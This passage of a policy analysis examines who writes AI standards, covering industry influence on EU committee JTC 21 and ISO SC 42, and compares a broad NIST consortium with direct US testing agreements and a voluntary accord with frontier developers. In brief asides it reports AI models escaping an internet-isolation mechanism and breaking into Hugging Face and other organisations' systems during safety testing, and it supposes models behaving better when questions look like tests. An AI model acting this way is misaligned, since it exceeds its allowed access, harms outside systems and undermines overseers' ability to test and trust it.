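How members are classified also matters. If two of the evaluators earn most of their income from developers, the companies may in effect have 12 votes, which is enough to block the proposal. ANSI classifies consultants by the interests of their employers or of the sponsors they represent, which would move the two evaluators into the companies' category and put that category over the limit. ANSI also forbids organisations to create categories to avoid the balance rules, for example by giving "large developers" and "small developers" ten seats each when both want the same thing.

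Companies do not always vote together, as the dispute over Microsoft's browser showed. In the US consortium, no vote would be binding, because NIST's manager has final authority, but the balance among groups would still affect which text the manager received.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

Much of the evidence on participation in AI standards work comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is writing standards for high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Companies therefore have a lot to gain from lenient standards.

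CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they worked on JTC 21, or whom others described as doing so. Of the 143 people it found, 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 from other groups.

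The group also looked at the few national committees that publish their membership. These committees matter because national delegations, not individual experts, vote on the drafts.

| Committee | People identified | From industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultants | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Total not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
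| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The JTC 21 sample is far from complete. The Commission put the number of experts at over 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, the sample would be missing 157 people, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 26% to 78%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the sample alone can't show whether industry has a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertised their membership. That seems too confident, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn.

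In its reply to the European Ombudsman, however, the European Commission said that a questionnaire launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still the majority.

The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If the campaigners had counted their 24 consultants as independents, 62% of their sample would have come from outside industry. Readers cannot check whether the survey did this, because its results are on an internal platform. A consultant whose clients include AI developers should not count as independent, but not every consultant should count as industry. Under ANSI's rule, somebody would have to ask who was paying each consultant.

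A headcount also doesn't show how much each person does. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can join several national committees through their local offices. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. That is a single anecdote, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described colleagues from one company supporting each other across national delegations.

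The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that consumer, union and small-business representatives and several non-profits were among about 200 registered participants at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. But the four organisations that the EU recognises as representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

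### The international committee

NIST's zero drafts are intended for SC 42, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies as the most active body writing international AI standards. A balanced American draft could therefore pass through a much less balanced committee before it becomes a standard.

Data on SC 42's membership are poor. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People who had attended both committees said that large technology companies dominated SC 42 much more than JTC 21. The most recent count the campaign group could find was from 2004 and covered ISO standards in general. Industry and consultants made up about half of participants, and non-governmental organisations made up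 3%. Membership may have changed a great deal since then.

### Does expertise justify a majority?

Industry's usual defence is that most of the people who understand AI systems work for companies. The European Commission made this case to the Ombudsman, arguing that the work needs "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It added that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers from JTC 21.

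This is a good argument for having companies on the committee, but a weaker one for giving them most of the votes. A developer's engineers know better than a nurse how to run 2,000 questions through a chatbot, but they have no special knowledge of how many dangerous answers a hospital should tolerate. The AI Act leaves that second kind of question to standards too, because it requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable".

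In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget advises agencies that standards for units or test methods, if mainly empirical, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. A consortium could apply this idea to its committees by letting specialists choose the formula for a margin of error while a balanced group sets the pass mark. This division would not always be clear, because choosing test questions is partly technical but can also determine the result.

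### From attendance to capture

Capture means steering a public body or process toward the interests of the group it depends on or oversees. Attendance figures cannot prove capture, because a committee full of engineers from technology companies might write a strict standard, and a balanced committee might accept a weak draft because nobody had time to read it. To show capture, a researcher has to find out what companies asked for, whether the text changed in their favor, and whether it would have changed that way without their requests.

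Research on AI standards has mostly raised the concern without completing those steps. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that the vast majority of those involved represent the AI industry. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that the resulting standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms.

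Corporate Europe Observatory went further and traced one standard, using public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in AI standards. SC 42 had published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert on both committees, large American companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. The standard treats risk as a threat to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a developer following the standard's approach might let its chatbot keep giving some dangerous advice if fixing the problem would cost more than the likely lawsuits.

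The push failed. The Commission found the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line, keep what fitted and change the rest. The dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but a company that sells worldwide also has an ordinary reason to prefer one international standard. The episode is good evidence that companies tried to influence the rules and could slow them down, though it is also evidence that they did not control the outcome.

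The study's main limits are its anonymous interviews and its sponsor, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and later complained to the Ombudsman about this process. The researchers also had no access to minutes, so they could not check who had said what.

Researchers had better records for a study outside AI, *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026). The study, for Transparency International EU, compared officials' recorded meetings and companies' lobbying positions before the EU passed a law weakening its rules on companies' sustainability reporting and supply chains. It concluded that officials had relied on limited closed-door consultations in which large companies and those linked to US interests were over-represented. This method misses unrecorded conversations, and a match between a company's request and the final law does not prove that the request caused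 the outcome, since officials may already have wanted the same thing. To repeat the study on the US consortium, researchers would need its meeting records and drafts.

### Paying civil society to take part

The EU gives grants to the four recognised organisations. According to the European Commission, average annual funding for all their standards work, not only AI, is €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards.

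The money seems to have helped. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and Small Business Standards leads the one on risk management. But Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the campaigners that combining colleagues' feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job.

Civil society groups and unions have seven members on the illustrative committee with reserved seats. Paying each member $20,000 a year for one day a week would cost $140,000 a year, or 1.4% of the US institute's budget. Paying all seven to work full time would cost $700,000, or 7%. NIST would have to make these payments outside the CRADA, for example through a grant.

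Payment lets people attend meetings, but it does not give them a vote or years of experience with the procedures. One non-profit expert said it had taken nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents. A group that relies on the agency for its staff's salaries may also hesitate to criticise it, so the grants should run for several years and come from an office that does not manage the committee.

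### Disclosing who pays

ANSI requires organisations to give interested parties, on request, each voting member's name, affiliation and interest category. People who serve as individuals must also reveal who sponsors them. JTC 21 has no equivalent rule. Its platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct generally stops participants from revealing one another's affiliations. A consultant can therefore argue for a client's position without others in the meeting knowing about the client.

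Disclosure takes little effort, since each member only has to fill in a yearly form. Some consultants might leave because their clients insist on secrecy, but a committee can probably do without advice from someone who won't say who is paying for it. The harder problem is that declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. If the committee knows that two evaluators depend on developers but still counts them as independent, disclosure doesn't change the result of the vote.

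### Publishing minutes and dissents

JTC 21's minutes and membership list are open to its members but not to the public. The European Commission (2025) cited data protection and copyright as reasons, and noted that anyone could ask to join through their national standards body. It later argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

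Corporate Europe Observatory took this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In April 2026 she wrote, in a letter included in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that important issues about access to the committee's records still needed to be addressed. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

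Open minutes would make developers less willing to discuss their products' failures. A consortium could reduce this problem by publishing members' positions and dissenters' reasons, while leaving out test results and trade secrets. For example, if it reported that three members objected to a textbook-only test because it would miss most of the dangerous answers, hospitals would learn what to ask their suppliers without any one product being exposed.

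Even complete minutes would not record what happens before a meeting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said a large company would settle matters in several national committees beforehand.

### Independent chairs

A chair or working-group leader often decides whether the members have reached consensus, so it is risky to give the job to a company with a product at stake. The EU avoided this risk with its code of practice by appointing experts with no financial interest in the result.

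Suitable chairs are scarce because someone who knows enough about frontier models to lead the discussion has probably worked for a developer or received money from one, or hopes to. The EU's chairs were unpaid, which further limits who can serve. Paying a chair half of a $200,000 salary would cost $100,000 a year per committee.

An independent chair also has to work with the drafts that members bring. Shrishak said that JTC 21 documents often started from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies with an internal policy to submit could shape the document from the start. If the developer of the hospital chatbot submits a 40-page test procedure and the patients' group submits two pages of comments, even a fair chair will probably start from the 40 pages. The chair could instead ask a developer and a hospital to write the first draft together, though this would take longer.

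### A final say for the agency

An agency with final authority can reject a bad text even if the committee has agreed on it. NIST's manager has this power inside the consortium. US agencies can also decline a finished voluntary consensus standard that they find impractical, and the definition of "impractical" in Circular A-119 includes failing to meet the agency's needs.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that such a power can work, but the agency needs people who understand the drafts. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. The US institute would struggle to spare that many people on $10 million a year.

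An agency that rejects a proposed standard still needs a better one. The European Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content while a standards body is drafting. It can write its own specifications if the final standards are inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so, even though the standards were late. Companies know that an agency facing a deadline may accept a mediocre standard because it has no alternative.

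The agency itself can also be captured. If it depends on developers for models and volunteers, or if a new administration wants fewer obstacles for AI companies, it could use its final say to overrule even a balanced committee. Requiring it to explain its decisions would help a little. US agencies already have to report their reasons when they use their own standard in place of a voluntary consensus one. NIST could also publish its reasons whenever it rejects a consortium committee's recommendation, which would take a few hours of staff time. A patients' group that had supported a rejected test could then see whether NIST had found a flaw in it or had decided it would cost developers too much.

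## Is a broad consortium better than direct agreements with a few developers?

A government can seek expertise and model access from a broad consortium, or it can deal directly with the few companies that build the most capable models. In 2026 the US government mostly dealt directly with companies. By mid-October it had testing agreements with frontier developers, an unpublished framework for reviewing new models, a signed accord with six companies and a White House task force, none of which depends on the consortium.

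### The direct route in 2026

The US institute signed two testing agreements in 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, and NIST issued a release about its agreements with frontier developers on 5 May 2026. Such agreements let the institute's staff test a model before its public release, which consortium membership does not allow.

President Trump added a second channel on 2 June with an executive order. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, the order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access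 for up to 30 days before a wider release. Between these two stages, there is a narrower release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

Companies had some influence on the 30-day period. The original draft allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies pushed for 14, according to Aletihad (2026).

On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks. One of her sources said that officials had not clearly defined either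 condition. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch for review by officials from several parts of the administration. A developer may also have to limit its own employees' use of the model during the review. That would be a real constraint, since companies often use new models internally before selling them.

The accord followed on 29 September. Trump posted the one-page text on his social network, signed by the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the signatories recommend that each developer have internal controls that track what its models can do in fields such as biology and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an outside auditor should check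 them, and an independent board committee should read the auditor's reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

Several of the signatories already did some of this, and it had not always worked. Deutscher notes that an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

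The task force, named the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027, 120 days later, to settle how the government should handle AI. One working group will deal with the accord, and a vice-chair will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

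Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Outreach is weaker than membership because officials choose which groups to contact and can end the contact when they like.

### Why deal with only a few companies?

Some findings are dangerous to share. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can write working attacks on hospital computers. The developer and the government's security staff need to know, but attackers could use the same details until hospitals had installed a fix. If each organisation that knew had a 1% chance of leaking the details that year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be

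1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

for six organisations, and

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁷ ≈ 85%

for all 187 or so on the consortium's October list. The 1% is invented, and a large group could limit who sees what, but it would then have created a small circle of its own.

The consortium is also slow. Its contract includes a 30-day review before anyone publishes results, which alone would take up the government's whole window for examining a covered model. A working group that first had to agree on what to test would not reach agreement before the product went on sale.

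A developer is more likely to share an unreleased model with a few government testers than with a group that includes its competitors. Consortium members don't have to provide a model, so a consortium with hundreds of members might have less to test than an institute with two good agreements.

Finally, few companies can build the models that worry governments most. Khan (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Some of the most alarming recent incidents also came from this group. Nolan reported that by August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety testing. Workshops with universities or patients' groups could not have prevented these break-ins. Officials with full access to the five companies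 could examine nearly all of the relevant models.

This argument strongly supports confidential testing of dangerous capabilities, but it is much weaker support for letting the same few people decide what counts as safe.

### What a small circle misses

The hospital chatbot from the earlier examples could pass every test in the June order and still fail to recognise a heart attack, because those tests check for hacking ability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that the six signatories, left to themselves, would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and whether people can control it. All three matter, but a hospital could not learn from them whether a patient who described chest pain as a tight feeling would get an ambulance.

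Khan finds the same narrowness in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, published in June. The proposal defines safety by the most catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harm. She considers this focus defensible because it covers the potential catastrophes, but also convenient because it shifts the burden from the developers to the government.

Secrecy about the criteria has also lost the government some trust. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the August framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government may need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, partly because Congress needs them to write good laws.

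The open letter's signatories are an unusual mixture, including the progressive Center for American Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the Consumer Federation of America, which walked out of the facial recognition talks in 2015. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance also signed, which means that even members of NIST's consortium had to ask for the rules in an open letter.

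Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to detect. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration did not clear a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing.

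The Defense Department was in a legal fight with Anthropic throughout this period, which gave people reason to suspect retaliation. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration on most things, acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know what standard the model failed or whether OpenAI's model met it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected to the secrecy. He told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

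A broad consortium would help with this only if it published its methods and the government then used them. The present US consortium offers little protection, and adding another 200 members would not change that, because members take no part in these reviews and may not speak freely about their own work.

### The smaller developers' complaint

Smaller companies worry that customers will treat the government's review as a seal of approval. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to be outside the August framework. Their developers avoid a review that could delay a launch, but Nolan reported a fear that buyers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. The exclusion is also odd from a security standpoint, because some of the models that most worry US officials are open-weight releases from China.

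Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, made this complaint most angrily in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September. He accused a few dominant companies of using fear to win an exemption from competition rules, and called the result a cartel. His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

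Gomez has an obvious interest here, because Cohere sells to banks and defence ministries, the customers most likely to ask for an approved model. The precedent is good evidence that an official list without published criteria keeps newcomers out. It is less clear that more competition would have prevented the bad ratings, because the issuers of the securities also paid for the ratings, and a fourth agency might have won business by rating even more generously.

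NIST's consortium partly addresses the complaint, since its members include Cohere, which did not sign the accord. But Cohere would gain more from published criteria than from membership, because a company of any size could read the criteria and test its own model against them.

### What may competitors agree on?

Antitrust law limits what companies can do together in either arrangement. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

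An agreement to slow down is risky under antitrust law because it limits what customers can buy. Two developers who agreed to hold back better chatbots for six months might have good safety reasons, but they would also protect their existing products from some competition. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can normally collect three times the damages. If the delay cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, the damages would be $120 million and the developers would owe $360 million.

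The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on research ventures, reduces this risk for some joint work. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture. If its members have notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff generally collects only actual damages, or $120 million in the example. The 2004 law at issue in the NSS Labs case gives similar protection to balanced standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

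This protects developers from some of the consequences but does not exempt them from the law. Developers that jointly designed a test for dangerous medical advice would probably face little legal risk. If they also promised one another not to sell a chatbot until 2028, calling the work research would probably not protect them. Informal White House approval would not make an illegal agreement legal either.

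The question became urgent in September, when Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said within a few days that AI development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Each company could have slowed on its own, but none wanted to fall behind, so the industry's proposals depended on companies acting together and to some extent on regulation. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

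Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need other evidence that the companies had an understanding. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious about the next safety meeting. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

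The White House has sent mixed signals. A week before the accord, Trump said the government would watch the industry closely through the Justice Department, but the accord encouraged the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Council on Foreign Relations regards this clause as an overlooked concession.

Antitrust law modestly favors broad membership. A balanced standards body qualifies for protection that a private group of six companies might not get. Customers and smaller rivals in the consortium would also be quick to object if a safety proposal mainly protected the largest sellers.

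### Could the industry regulate itself?

Some developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Engineers who face the same attack can discuss it there without having to explain the basics. But deployers and civil society groups have no comparable role in the Forum, and it has no public authority over its members.

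A self-regulatory organisation would go further by setting rules for its members. In an October forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicted that Clayton would probably give the six signatories implicit approval to create one. This is plausible partly because Clayton once chaired the SEC, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. Neither the companies nor the White House appears to have announced such a body.

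Nguyen thinks nobody would trust six AI companies that defined safety for themselves. He wants a second class of members, including government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health-care companies that deploy frontier models. These members would advise on standards and could complain publicly, or to a government overseer, if the AI companies ignored them. He also suggests that civil society groups nominate one organisation to speak for them about the worst harms. That would be efficient, but a single organisation would struggle to represent both a patients' group and a privacy campaign.

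The comparison to FINRA overstates the authority that an AI version based on the accord would have. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC has to approve its rules. The AI version would have none of these powers unless Congress granted them. A company that disliked a standard could leave, as the advertisers left the Do Not Track talks.

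Congress has considered private auditors as another option. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, the June House draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor licensed by the US institute. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It would report to the institute, which could withdraw the auditor's licence for using obsolete methods or failing to stay independent. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the institute, ten times what it gets now.

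This would give outsiders access that neither a consortium nor a voluntary accord can guarantee. But the developer would choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that went wrong with credit ratings. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited, so a careless auditor would mainly risk losing its licence. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government staff might do the job faster and more independently than a new private industry.

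| Arrangement | Who can examine an unreleased model | Who sets the methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's testing agreements | Institute staff | Mainly the institute and the developer | Outsiders can check little |
| August framework | Officials from several agencies | Security officials | Unpublished criteria |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each company examines its own | Member companies | No place for critics |
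| Self-regulatory organisation, if created | Depends on its rules | Companies, perhaps with advisers | No power without a law |
| Licensed auditors, if Congress agrees | Auditors that developers hire | Auditors, under the institute's licence | Auditors depend on their clients |
| US consortium | No member has a right to | Working groups, under NIST | Little published, and no guaranteed access |

### Confidential testing by few, methods written by many

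Direct agreements with a few developers and a broad consortium suit different jobs, so a government could use both. Developers have raised this idea before. *ai labs statements on governance*, a collection of AI companies' policy statements, includes an earlier proposal for licensing or registering models above a certain capability level. It also suggests that the government use "multi-stakeholder processes" to develop and update safety standards and evaluation requirements.

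In a two-tier design for the hospital chatbot, a working group of nurses, patients, statisticians and developers would first publish a procedure for testers to collect questions from recent patients, remove identifying details, have two nurses score every answer, and report the failure rate with its margin of error. The institute would follow this procedure to gather 2,000 questions and keep them secret so that no developer could train a model on them. Its staff would then test the unreleased chatbot under a separate agreement with the developer. They would give the developer the details and tell the public which procedure they used and whether the chatbot met the pass mark.

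The patients' group would never see the unreleased model, but it would not need to, because it would already have influenced where the questions come from, the part it understood best. A smaller developer could follow the published procedure with its own questions and find out roughly how it would do.

Weapons are harder to fit into this scheme because a detailed method for testing whether a chatbot can help somebody make a pathogen might itself help that person. The consortium could still write the rules on sample sizes, the independence of the scorers and what a public summary must contain, while specialists with security clearances wrote the questions. Hacking tests would fall somewhere in between, since the broad tier could do less as the subject became more dangerous.

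The United States already has something like both tiers, since the consortium's contract excludes the national-security testing that the institute does under its agreements. The connection between them is hard to see because officials are keeping the June order's benchmarking process classified, and NIST has not named a consortium method that the institute uses on unreleased models. If nobody has to use the consortium's methods, members could spend two years writing a good one and never learn whether it was useful.

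The institute also has to share what it learns with the working group. If the institute's testers found that models behaved better whenever a question looked like part of a test, the working group would have to write different questions. The testers could report this finding without naming a model.

The two tiers would not remove the influence of large companies, though research on capture has found such influence hard to prove. A large developer would work in both tiers, helping the consortium write the method and then discussing the result alone with the institute. In OpenAI's proposal, the institute would develop new ways of measuring frontier risks together with the companies it was measuring. Khan warns that if the institute can revise its standards at any time, whoever has the most technical skill can keep influencing them.

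### What would show that it works?

A simple first check is whether anyone uses the consortium's methods. If the institute ran 40 confidential tests in a year, it could publish how many followed a consortium procedure without revealing any results. A figure near zero would suggest that the broad tier served little practical purpose.

It is harder to find out whether broad participation makes the tests better. The institute could run two tests on each new model, with the same budget: one designed by the developer and the institute alone, and one based on the consortium's method. It would then see what went wrong after release. The task force's planned reporting system could record some of these failures, but a system built for breaches and hacks may miss a patient who stayed at home, so the hospital and the patients' group would have to report such cases.

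Suppose 50 serious failures came to light within a year. The first test had caught 20 of them in advance and the consortium's test 35, with 18 caught by both. The consortium's test alone caught 17, and the first test alone caught 2. If the two tests were equally good and the failures were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. A split of 10 to 9 would suggest that the extra members had added very little.

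Real failures would not be fully independent, because one flaw in a model can cause dozens of bad answers. The institute would have to group related failures, and with about five frontier developers, it might need several years to collect enough groups.

Somebody with access to both tiers would also have to look for leaks, delays and favouritism. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, could compare how long each company waited and whether models with similar results were treated alike. If one company's model was released after 30 days and a rival's, with the same scores, after 90, the auditors could ask for the reason and publish a summary without disclosing what either model could do. That would test the suspicion of favouritism, which nobody outside the government can do for the decisions of June 2026.
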